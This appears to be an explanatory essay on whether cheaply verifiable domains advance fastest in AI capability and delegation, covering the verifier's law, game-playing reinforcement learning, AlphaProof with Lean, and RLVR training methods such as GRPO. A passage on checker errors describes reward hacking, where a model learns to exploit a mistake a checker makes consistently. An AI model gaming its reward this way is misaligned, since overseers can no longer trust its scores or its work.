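# Whether cheap verification makes domains advance fastest in both AI capability and delegation

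## The claim and the ideas it rests on

A programmer fixing a bug often starts with a failing test, a short program that runs the faulty code and stops with an error. Once the test passes, the programmer knows within seconds that the fix does at least what the test checks for. A manager who writes a strategy memo has no such test. Colleagues who read the memo disagree about it, and the company may need two years to learn whether the advice was good, by which time many other things will have changed too.

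Both need verification, which means finding out whether a finished piece of work is right or good enough. The programmer has an automatic checker, a program that verifies an output without human effort. The rules of chess, written as code, can serve as one, and so can proof checkers, which confirm every step of a formal mathematical argument. The memo is judgment-heavy work, meaning that only expert opinion or results that take time to appear can establish how good it is.

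This difference may largely explain where AI gets good first. Developers can train a model against an automatic checker, letting it attempt a task repeatedly and learn from the results. Cheap checks also make people more willing to delegate, which means giving a task to an AI agent and using the result without doing the task themselves. If delegated work then supplies material for more training, the two effects reinforce each other, and AI should improve fastest in the domains where people delegate soonest. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026), a paper on open-ended AI, states as fact that AI discovery has advanced fastest in code, mathematics, algorithm design, theorem proving and simulation-heavy science, where verification is cheap, formal and automated. The claims about delegation and about feedback between the two effects are less obvious.

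### Imitation and reinforcement learning

The language models behind chatbots and coding agents learn in two main ways. They start by imitating human text. The developer trains the model to predict each next word in an enormous body of writing, so it picks up whatever facts, styles and methods people wrote down. This training doesn't require anything to check whether the model's output is correct, but it rewards the model for matching what people wrote even when they were wrong.

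In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, something scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Human raters can supply the scores, but they are slow and expensive. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses an automatic checker instead. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an account of mathematical discovery with AI, describes the compiler of Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, as the supreme verifier in mathematics. A proof that compiles earns the reward without anyone having to read it.

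### Wei's verifier's law

The best-known statement of the training half of the claim is a short blog post by the AI researcher Jason Wei, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025). A task has asymmetry of verification when its solutions are much easier to check than to produce. A sudoku takes a long time to solve, because the solver has to try many candidates against the constraints, but almost no time to check. A website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, but any layperson can quickly see whether it works.

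Other tasks are close to symmetric. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and following someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing one's own. Some tasks take longer to check than to do. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing the essay. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes one sentence, but finding out whether it benefits a general population would take years.

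The asymmetry depends as much on the question being asked as on the work. A layperson can tell that the website loads and the photos appear, but it is harder to tell whether the code is free of security holes. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) uses security as its example of the hard extreme, where the code may be fairly easy to write but a rigorous check can require formal verification or a full audit.

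From the asymmetry Wei draws the "verifier's law". It holds that developers can train AI for a task more or less easily in direct proportion to how easily the results can be checked, and that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. Wei breaks verifiability into five conditions:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
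3. Scale: a checker can handle many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check follows the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem by how good they are.

The bug fix does well on the first three conditions, but does well on the fourth only if the tests are good. The memo does badly on nearly every condition. Most AI benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) fall short on the fifth because each answer is either right or wrong, but developers can get a graded score by averaging over many examples.

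Wei reasons that a neural network learns through many small adjustments, so it learns most when it can make a lot of them and each carries a lot of information. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. One problem it worked on was finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of unit size. This problem meets all five conditions, and Wei expected AI to solve every solvable problem of this kind within a few years.

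The law is loosely stated. "Proportional" has no units, and because the law covers only tasks that are possible to solve, a defender can always explain a persistent failure by saying the task is impossible. Wei's main evidence is that most benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved most of them. But Wei also says that it would be hard for a benchmark that failed the first four conditions to become popular. There are therefore few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison, and the record would look much the same if AI had been improving at everything.

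According to the post, people can also make a task easier to check by preparing in advance. A competition maths problem is easy to check with the answer key, and a coding problem is quick to check once someone has written enough test cases. This works very well for training but much less well in use, because a person who hands a new problem to an AI agent usually has no answer key. A domain can therefore be easy to check for the developer who trains the model and hard to check for the customer who relies on it. The website has the opposite problem. A customer can click through it in ten minutes, but a training run needs a score for every attempt, and ten minutes of a person's attention is far too much for each one.

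### Karpathy's version

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and a founding member of OpenAI, draws on economic history to reach a similar view in *Verifiability*. He argues that the best predictor of computers' effect on jobs in the 1980s would have been whether someone could specify the task by writing down its rules. Typing, bookkeeping and calculation by hand were exposed because programmers could turn them into fixed procedures. Karpathy calls hand-written programs Software 1.0. In Software 2.0, developers state an objective and use training to search for a neural network that meets it. He argues that the predictor of automation is now whether anyone can verify the result.

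Karpathy's test is whether an AI can practise the task. The environment has to be resettable, so that the AI can start a new attempt; efficient, so that many attempts are practical; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score each one. The first condition, which has no counterpart in Wei's list, excludes many tasks. For example, a negotiator may get a fast and fairly clear result, learning within the hour that a deal has collapsed, but cannot return to the starting point and try again with the same counterparty.

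Where these conditions fail, the ability has to come from generalization, meaning that skill learned on some tasks carries over to others, or from weaker means such as imitation. Karpathy therefore expects a "jagged" frontier, with mathematics and code advancing quickly, perhaps beyond top experts, while progress is slower on creative and strategic tasks and on those that mix real-world knowledge, context and common sense. The list of fast-advancing tasks also includes increasing the time people spend watching videos, which shows that a program can score something exactly even when it isn't worth much.

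### The argument in full

Wei and Karpathy write mostly about training and automation. The wider argument adds people's decisions to delegate, and a loop. It goes like this:

1. Cheap checks give better training, because a model can make many attempts and get a reliable score for each.
2. Cheap checks make delegation pay sooner, because a person who can confirm a result in a minute risks little by letting an AI try.
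3. Delegated work returns data, in the form of real tasks, attempts at them and verdicts on the attempts, and developers can train on it.
4. Therefore domains with cheap checks pull ahead in both capability and delegation, and their lead grows.

The premise about training would be weaker if models learned just as much without an automatic checker, and there is already some evidence that they do. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared reinforcement learning on different kinds of prompts with different sources of reward. In maths and code, where a checker should help most, training on ordinary chat prompts with scores from a reward model (a neural network that rates answers) improved performance nearly as much as RLVR on maths problems did. Gains on open-ended tasks required the reward model, and training with the checker levelled off whatever the prompts. The main models were small, though,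 at 3 to 8 billion parameters, and short training runs may mostly bring out abilities that a model already has from imitation. A long run that pushes a large model past human experts might depend far more on exact scores.

The premise about delegation would be in doubt if people handed over work just as readily when they could not check it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) attributes the early success of chatbots and image generators to people's ability to judge the output intuitively and at negligible cost, as the premise predicts. But it also argues that as agents take on longer tasks, automation keeps getting cheaper while checking gets more expensive, because feedback comes late and expertise is scarce. It predicts that firms will respond by deploying AI unverified. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who weighs doing a task alone against the cost of using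 AI, checking its output and redoing what it gets wrong. In this model, small changes in the worker's ability or the AI's can abruptly shift the worker between no delegation, delegation with checks and delegation without checks. If that is right, better AI can increase delegation in a domain where checking never became cheap.

The data premise could fail for more practical reasons. Contracts or privacy rules could keep developers from accessing the data, or models could learn nothing from it that they hadn't already learned from the developers' own practice problems.

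The conclusion could be false even if all three premises are true, because the effects may be too small to matter. It implies that the lead will widen, so a constant gap would be evidence against the loop but not against the individual premises. Software would probably have led anyway, because so much code is public and many of the people who build AI are programmers. A better test is a domain that has excellent checkers but neither of those advantages. If AI improves slowly there, easy verification was not the main reason for software's lead.

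### Is checking easier than producing?

These ideas rest on the intuition that checking is usually easier than producing, which not everyone shares. Part of its prestige comes from computer science. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most researchers believe that some of these problems have no quick method of solution. But a problem is in NP only if its solutions are easy to check, so this is little evidence about problems outside NP. There, checking can be harder than producing. For example, writing a program that halts is trivial, but no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it halts.

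John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want), thinks that solutions to most real problems are hard to check. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) uses household goods such as keyboards, carpets and refrigerators as examples. Wentworth argues that anyone who researches one of these in depth will usually find that it is worse than it should be, in ways the buyer never noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. Manufacturers have no reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice. Outsourced code has the same problem. A customer could in principle demand a formal proof that the code does what they want, but stating what they want in a formal language takes at least as much work as writing the code.

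The title refers to Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Wentworth reads him as believing that checking is generally easy and that delegation is therefore fundamentally sound. Defenders of the slogan "verification is easier than generation" have several answers. Someone who asks for a program that halts can reject any obscure program and insist on one that obviously halts. For the refrigerator, the relevant comparison is between spotting its flaws and building a better one from scratch. Spotting the flaws is plainly no harder, and nobody has to find all of them. One commenter under Wentworth's post argued that a buyer with little time to choose can still gain a lot, even if months of study would have uncovered something better.

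The checker may also have help from a second model. The alignment researcher Jan Leike, in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, concedes that people are bad at finding bugs in a large body of code. But if a second model points to a possible bug, judging whether it is real is much easier than finding it. This seems right, but the delegator wants to know that no serious bugs remain, and confirming reported bugs cannot establish that, however many there are. Subtle errors can survive expert scrutiny even in mathematics. An unintentional error in Alfred Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem went unnoticed for eleven years.

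Measurements on AI models mostly support the slogan, within limits. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models solve frontier maths problems and then judge each step of their own solutions, while human annotators determined which steps were correct. The models consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right when solving. A model that approved every step would have scored the same on both, so the models were finding some real errors. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* counted the tool calls that models needed in web-search tasks and found that the advantage of checking over searching grew as the tasks got harder.

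*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models were better at checking answers, relative to their skill at solving, on sudoku and on 3SAT, a logic puzzle that asks for true-or-false values satisfying a long list of conditions. They had no such advantage when checking the product of two matrices or a recalled fact, because checking took essentially the same knowledge as producing the answer.

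All of these experiments needed a right answer to score against, so they could only include tasks where someone could determine that answer, which excludes Wentworth's refrigerator.

The argument about domains requires only that some kinds of work be much easier to check than others, which neither camp denies. Wentworth's objection weakens the premise about delegation. Buyers in the refrigerator story check what they can see, are satisfied, and buy, even though they can't check the rest. If people treat AI work the same way, they will delegate plenty of it in domains where their checks are poor, and the errors they miss will end up in whatever data comes back from that work.

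The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes a position between the two in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). Carlsmith argues that alignment research is much easier to evaluate when people can test it through experiments, formal methods or both. Carlsmith would automate a great deal of that research first and use the results to help automate the conceptual work safely. This is a hopeful version of the same pattern, in which the domain that is easier to check advances first and then helps the others advance.

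## Games and perfect simulators, where checking cost almost nothing

Board games are the longest-running test of the premise about training. A game has exact rules, so a program can list every legal move and work out where each one leads. It resets instantly, a computer can play it millions of times, and nobody disputes who won. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) gives much the same reasons for working on games and describes an early program that made good use of these properties.

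### TD-Gammon

TD-Gammon was a neural network that learned backgammon by playing both sides. Given a position, it estimated how the game would end. It chose the legal move that led to the position it rated highest. After every move, the training algorithm shifted the network's earlier estimates a little towards its newest one, and at the end of the game it shifted them towards the actual result. The simplest version received no outside information about good play except that result.

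The network started with random weights and played so badly that its early games could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in a normal human game. It picked up basic tactics within a few thousand games, and after 200,000 it played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from a database of expert games. Tesauro then added hand-made descriptions of the position to the network's input, which made it much stronger. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point.

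Tesauro thought the dice had helped by forcing the program into varied positions and ensuring that even random play eventually finished a game. Without dice, a program that only plays itself may see a narrow range of positions and settle on a bad strategy that happens to work against its own play.

### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

Go was much harder. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, nobody managed to write down good rules of thumb for it, so programs had to learn the game from data. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict human experts' moves, then improved by playing against itself. It beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

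AlphaGo Zero used no human games at all. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a cycle that it repeated throughout training:

1. Play: the best network so far plays Go against itself. For each position it gives a probability to every move and estimates who will win.
2. Search: before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, concentrating on moves that the network favours or that have looked good so far. The moves it explores most are usually much better than the network's first guesses, and it chooses among them.
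3. Score: when the game ends, the program applies the rules and records +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
4. Update: the training algorithm adjusts the network to bring its move probabilities closer to those from the search, and its forecasts closer to the actual results. If the new network wins more than 55% of its test games against the old one, it takes over and the cycle starts again.

Let *p* be the network's move probabilities, *v* its forecast, *π* the probabilities from the search and *z* the result. Training reduces (*z* − *v*)² − *π*·log *p*, plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term shrinks as the forecasts improve, and the second shrinks as the network's move probabilities get closer to those from the search.

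The second term matters because a win or a loss gives very little information about a game of 150 moves. Go does badly on Wei's fifth condition, which is graded scores. The search makes up for this by giving the network something to learn from at every move.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in about three days and then won 100–0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for about 40 days and 29 million games, won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning method but had started from human games and used hand-made features.

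Silver and colleagues also trained a second network of the same design to imitate expert moves. It was stronger at first and remained better at predicting what human experts would play, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours. The two differed mainly in the source and amount of their training signal. The imitator learned from a fixed set of human games, while the self-taught player could generate as many new games as time allowed.

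### AlphaZero

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied AlphaZero, a more general version of the method, to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaZero played a 100-game match against a leading program in each of the three.

| Game | Practice games | Training time | Opponent | Wins, draws, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
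| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28, 72, 0 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90, 2, 8 |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero (3-day version) | 60, 0, 40 |

The training times are short partly because 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips were generating games in parallel.

Strong play in Go clearly required more than easy verification. The rules had always determined an exact winner, and two earlier programs, NeuroGo and RLGO, had also learned the game through self-play, but both reached only a weak amateur level. AlphaGo Zero added a deep neural network, a search inside the training loop and far more computing power.

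To look ahead, the search also needed the exact position each move would lead to, which the rules of Go supply along with the final score. In many kinds of work, the finished product is easy to check, but there is no such way to try out a step in advance. A programmer can use a compiler to find out whether code builds, for example, but a chemist has no comparable way to find out what a reaction will produce before running it. Results from board games may therefore overstate how much easy checking can achieve on its own.

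### Where practice alone ran short

StarCraft II, a war game in which players build an economy and command hundreds of units, has as clear a winner as Go. But a player has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and sees only part of what the opponent is doing. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain why simple self-play fails in this game. Suppose a program has learned to fight with ground units. If it starts building aircraft and uses them clumsily, it loses more often, so training pushes it back to ground units. It would have to take thousands of correct steps in a row by chance before aircraft helped it win.

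Their program, AlphaStar, therefore started by imitating recorded human games. Imitation alone put it above 84% of ranked players. During reinforcement learning, a penalty for straying too far from human-like play kept a range of human strategies in use. In a smaller version of the experiment, agents reached a rating of 1,540 when trained with human data and 149 when trained without it, on a scale where a program that never acts scores 0.

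Self-play can also go in circles, with strategy A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. AlphaStar's developers responded with a league of opponents, some of which trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents. After 44 days of training, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked players.

OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five, without imitating human games. According to OpenAI (2019), it needed about 45,000 years of play, which it completed in ten months. It then beat the world champions 2–0 and won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public.

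Developers also supplied human knowledge in other ways. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that rewarding wins alone wasn't enough in practice. A game involves about 20,000 decisions, and the developers used their knowledge of Dota to add rewards for events along the way, such as collecting resources. They also wrote fixed rules for some decisions, including the order in which characters buy items. The program supported only 17 of the game's 117 characters. OpenAI had tried training with up to 25, but the program's play with the added characters wasn't improving fast enough to reach professional level before the match.

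In both games, the check was exact and took almost no effort. But it couldn't help the program learn good play it never happened to try, or show which of its thousands of decisions had led to a win.

### When the simulator is wrong

A board game's simulator is almost identical to the real game. Even Go required a small adjustment, because the usual human scoring rules are not well defined when a game stops before the players have settled their boundaries. AlphaGo Zero trained under rules that a program can always apply, but played its tournament games under Chinese rules. Judging by the results, the difference did little harm.

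Unlike a game simulator, a robot simulator can only approximate physical details such as friction, the softness of a fingertip, and the delay between a command and a movement. If the simulated surface has slightly too much friction, a robot hand may learn a grip that works in the simulator but drops the object in reality. The simulator's score is then a false acceptance, meaning the check has passed a wrong output. More practice in the simulator can make this worse by fitting the grip more closely to the wrong friction.

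Tesauro warned in 1995 that robot control and financial trading might lack the advantage of a fully simulated environment. A trading program may have only a fixed amount of past data to learn from, whereas a game can supply new experience indefinitely. OpenAI acknowledged that its methods could be impractical outside games and simulations because they needed so much experience.

A common remedy is to vary the simulator's friction, weights and delays between attempts, so that a skill has to work under many conditions. OpenAI used the training system behind OpenAI Five to teach a robot hand, entirely in simulation, to turn a block, and the skill worked on a physical hand. The simulator can do the checking for most of the training, but only trials on physical hardware can confirm that the skill works there, and those trials run at real-world speed and wear out equipment.

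### What people did with the skill

Games are poor evidence about delegation because few people wanted to hand over their game-playing. People play chess because they enjoy it or want to compete.

The analysis of backgammon positions is a partial exception. Experts began to settle arguments about a move with a "rollout", in which a program plays each candidate position to the end thousands of times with different dice and compares the average results. A single decision could take several hours of computing. Tesauro reports that experts almost always trusted TD-Gammon's rollouts. In one rollout, published in 1992, an opening move that nearly all experts had preferred for 30 years did worse than an alternative. A few top players then did well with the alternative in tournaments, and the old move almost disappeared from competition.

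This fits the premise about delegation fairly well, since players delegated a judgement and could then see whether that helped. But this is only one small community, and nobody's job depended on the answer.

The programs' skill also did not carry over to other work, so a business that wanted help with its accounts had no use for them. AlphaZero used one algorithm for all three board games, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each, and the network that beat Stockfish had learned nothing about shogi. OpenAI Five could play alongside human teammates without special training, which surprised its developers, but only in Dota.

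### AlphaProof and Lean

Language models offered a way to overcome this narrowness, because they start with broad knowledge of what people have written. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning method and used the proof checker Lean in place of a game. At each point, the system has a statement left to prove. Its moves are reasoning steps that Lean accepts, and it wins by completing the proof.

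In self-play, the opponent gets stronger along with the player, so the player always has a suitably hard game to practise on. Mathematics has no opponent, so a system that proves theorems needs a supply of problems, and people had written relatively few in Lean. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that the developers trained another model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into formal statements. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release for the later scientific paper, gives the number of formal statements as 80 million, presumably because one problem can yield many versions.

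For each statement, AlphaProof searched for a proof or a disproof. When Lean accepted one, the training algorithm used it to improve the language model, which could then attempt harder problems. Even a mistranslated problem is usually a definite mathematical statement, so the system can still learn from proving or disproving it.

When a problem was especially hard, AlphaProof generated variations of it and practised on those until it found a full solution. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls this test-time reinforcement learning and adds that AlphaProof sometimes found proofs that differed from the known human ones.

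At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. Some solutions took up to three days, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours. Neither system solved the two problems in combinatorics (roughly, the mathematics of counting and arrangement), although Lean would have checked a proof there as exactly as in algebra.

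People translated the contest problems into formal language by hand. A faulty translation does little damage in training, but in the contest it would have meant proving the wrong theorem. Lean can check that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the examiners' problem.

Later systems built on the same checker have done much better. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that on the 2025 Putnam, a difficult contest for university students, Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems, and two other systems, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, solved all 12. Seed-Prover 1.5's developers trained the language model itself to call on tools as it works.

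## How an automatic checker trains a language model

AlphaProof practised one proof step at a time, with Lean checking each step. Most reinforcement learning with an automatic checker is cruder. The model writes a complete answer, a program marks it right or wrong, and the training algorithm makes answers like the right ones more likely. Whether cheap verification leads to better training depends largely on how much a model can learn this way.

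### One round of training

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI describes training its R1 models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the model is practising competition mathematics and the developer has the final answer to every problem. One round goes like this:

1. Prompt: the training program gives the model a problem.
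2. Attempts: the model writes a group of separate solutions. It picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, so the solutions differ.
3. Score: the checker extracts the final answer from each solution and gives it 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Comparison: the algorithm works out how far each score lies above or below the group's average.
5. Update: the algorithm makes the tokens in above-average solutions slightly more likely and the tokens in below-average solutions slightly less likely.

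The comparison gives each attempt a number, its advantage. If attempt *i* has score *r_i*, then

*A_i* = (*r_i* − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation cover all the scores in the group. Say two of eight attempts are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so each correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If only one of the eight were correct, its advantage would be +2.65. A rare success therefore changes the model more than a common one.

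When all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. So the model learns nothing from a problem it always solves or never solves, however good the checker is.

To keep the updates small, the algorithm caps how far one update can shift a token's probability, and DeepSeek-AI added a penalty for letting the model drift from an earlier copy of itself.

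Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, including those in steps that contributed nothing. The useful steps stand out only over many attempts. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) show that GRPO makes a feature of the attempts, such as a particular shortcut, more common if it appears in a larger share of the successes than of the failures. They compare this with rejection fine-tuning, a simpler method that discards the failures and trains the model to imitate the successes, including any invalid steps in attempts that succeeded by luck. In their experiments, rejection fine-tuning produced many more invalid shortcuts than GRPO did, so a checker is useful partly because it identifies wrong answers.

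### What the checker has to supply

The first requirement for an automatic checker is low cost. DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero, the first of its R1 models, for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. A person who spent one minute checking each attempt would need more than 40 years of full-time work, while a computer can compare a number with an answer key at almost no cost. Running code is more expensive, because each program needs its own isolated environment, or sandbox, and the expense can be too much for a university lab. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) leaves coding out of its experiments mainly for this reason.

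The checker's speed matters because the algorithm needs scores for attempts by the current model or a very recent version of it. If a check takes an hour, training must either wait or use attempts that the model would no longer make.

A checker's random mistakes do less damage than its consistent ones. If the checker wrongly passes one of the six bad solutions in the same group of eight, three attempts now have an advantage of about +1.29, and the update reinforces the bad one as strongly as the two good ones. Over thousands of problems, random mistakes like this mostly cancel out, but the model can learn to exploit a mistake that the checker makes every time, which is called reward hacking. DeepSeek-AI avoided using neural networks to score reasoning tasks because it had seen them lead to reward hacking in large runs.

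Partial credit can give the algorithm something to learn from when every attempt in a group fails. If one program passes three of ten tests and the others pass none, the algorithm can use the difference in their scores. But this helps only if partial success leads towards a full solution. A program that always prints "no" may pass half the tests without making any progress on the problem.

Long tasks make this training harder. A pass-or-fail mark carries at most one bit of information, and less when one result is much more likely than the other. DeepSeek-AI eventually let each attempt run to 65,536 tokens, so a single mark might cover a text as long as a short book. A model trained to imitate human writing, by contrast, can learn from every token.

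Success also gets rarer as tasks get longer. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete a 500-step task in about 0.7% of attempts, if errors are independent and any single error causes failure. With 16 attempts per group, roughly nine groups in ten would contain no success and teach the model nothing, even if the automatic check at the end were perfect. The developer would still have to pay for all of those long attempts.

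### Tülu 3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" and fully documented how to turn Meta's Llama 3.1 base models into assistants. Others had already trained models by checking their answers against known ones or running their code, mostly to improve one skill. *Tülu 3* used this method as the last stage of general training, after the model had learned from example answers and from comparisons between better and worse ones.

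The training set had about 30,000 prompts of three kinds: school arithmetic, competition mathematics, and instructions with a constraint that a program can check, such as a word limit. A correct answer earned 10 points and anything else earned none. Training used PPO, an older algorithm that has a second neural network estimate how well an attempt should do instead of comparing attempts within a group.

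| Model size (parameters) | Competition maths (MATH) | School maths (GSM8K) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 42.0 → 43.7 | 84.3 → 87.6 | 33.5 → 34.5 |
| 70 billion | 62.3 → 63.0 | 93.5 → 93.5 | 49.6 → 49.8 |
| 405 billion | 59.9 → 67.3 | 94.2 → 95.5 | 49.8 → 51.4 |

The numbers are percentages before and after the RLVR stage. Most of the gains are small, and the chat score, which no checker had rewarded, barely changed. Adding a reward model's scores to the checker's made the results noisier and worse. Letting the model drift further from its starting point usually lowered its average across all benchmarks, even as it kept earning rewards on the training tasks.

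Two months later DeepSeek-AI reported a far larger effect. R1-Zero started from a base model, which had only learned to predict text, and was trained by reinforcement learning without any worked examples of reasoning. It earned one reward for a correct answer and another for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. Both figures are well above the average human competitor's.

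The model's answers also grew much longer during training, as it began to check its work and try other approaches. The training did not directly reward length or self-checking. Accuracy jumped at step 8,200, when the developers doubled the maximum length of an attempt.

Training with a rule-based checker made R1-Zero strong at math, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and it was weak at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek-AI fixed these problems in R1 by adding human-like examples and, for general requests, scores from reward models.

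### The method in 2026

RLVR is now a standard stage in training coding agents, according to *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026). *What is RLVR?*, a reference book by Kyars, lists mathematics, code, formal proofs, tool use and whole agent environments as sources of checkable rewards. Each of R1-Zero's attempts was one long answer, whereas an agent may now issue hundreds of commands before a program checks the result.

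In the coding study, developers took Kimi K2.7 Code, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, and trained it further with reinforcement learning alone on 1,700 tasks built by experts. In 700 of these tasks, the model worked at a computer's command line, and hidden tests written by experts graded what it produced. The trained model improved on all six outside benchmarks, by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. The 20-point gain is less impressive than it sounds, because it means completing five of 20 very long software builds instead of one.

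These checks run automatically, but people had to write them first. Some of the work of checking has moved from marking attempts to building tasks, which takes experts' time and is expensive. Building a task can still be worthwhile because each one serves for many attempts.

In *Ring-Zero*, the largest publicly described example, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model on checkable problems without any human-written solutions. They alternated reinforcement learning with a kind of self-imitation. After the first stage, they collected the model's shortest correct solution to each problem, cut the parts it judged redundant, and trained the original base model on the rest. This kept the reasoning from growing ever longer and made the next stage more stable. The trillion-parameter model learned more from each attempt than a 104-billion-parameter version and reached a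 higher level of performance.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

R1-Zero's AIME score may have jumped because training gave the model new methods, or because it made the model use its existing methods more reliably. If RLVR only improves reliability, training with a checker can't raise a model's ability in a domain far beyond what it learned by imitating human text, and the lead of easily checked domains should eventually level off.

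Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. On mathematics, they compared base models with versions that other researchers had trained with RLVR, and they ran similar comparisons on code and on problems with images. The trained models were clearly better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

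A model can reach the right number through a wrong argument, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. The base model had answered 25 such problems in a school-maths set, and for 24 of them it had produced at least one valid solution. In a separate training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. Training had made the model favour approaches that usually worked and lose some that worked occasionally.

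They also found that distillation, which means training a model on solutions written by a stronger one, raised the whole curve. Those solutions can contain methods that the weaker model would never have found through its own attempts.

Several 2026 studies found similar results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took 29 school-maths problems that a small model got wrong before training and right after it, and found that the untrained model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the untrained model already solved them 23.5% of the time, so they were not very hard for it. The same study found a modest but real improvement in reasoning when training continued for another 2,000 steps. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined the internals of models and concluded that training changes the final choice of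 output more than the internal representation of arithmetic errors. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a report from practitioners, the base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and the trained one solved 19, so the team cancelled a longer run.

Even if this is all RLVR does, it is very useful. Someone with an automatic checker could in principle run a base model a thousand times and keep whatever passes, but without one they would have to find the single good answer among the thousand themselves. A model that is usually right the first time is most valuable to users who can't check its answers, so a checker that only the developer has can still make the model more useful to everyone else.

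### Gains from random scores

One result suggests that the checker sometimes contributes little. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B model with several kinds of score and tested it on 500 competition problems. Its accuracy rose by 29.1 percentage points with correct scores, 21.4 with random scores, and 24.1 when only wrong answers were rewarded.

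Random scores should push a model in no consistent direction. Shao and colleagues trace the gain to the cap on each update, which limits the relative change in a token's probability. A token that already has a 90% probability can't become 20% likelier, so the cap never stops it from rising, but it does limit unlikely tokens. On balance, the updates strengthen whatever the model already tended to write.

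One such habit happened to be useful in this model, which often reasoned by writing out computer code that it couldn't run. Shao and colleagues found that its answers were right 60.9% of the time when they contained code and 28.0% when they didn't. Training with false scores raised the share of answers containing code from 65% to more than 90%.

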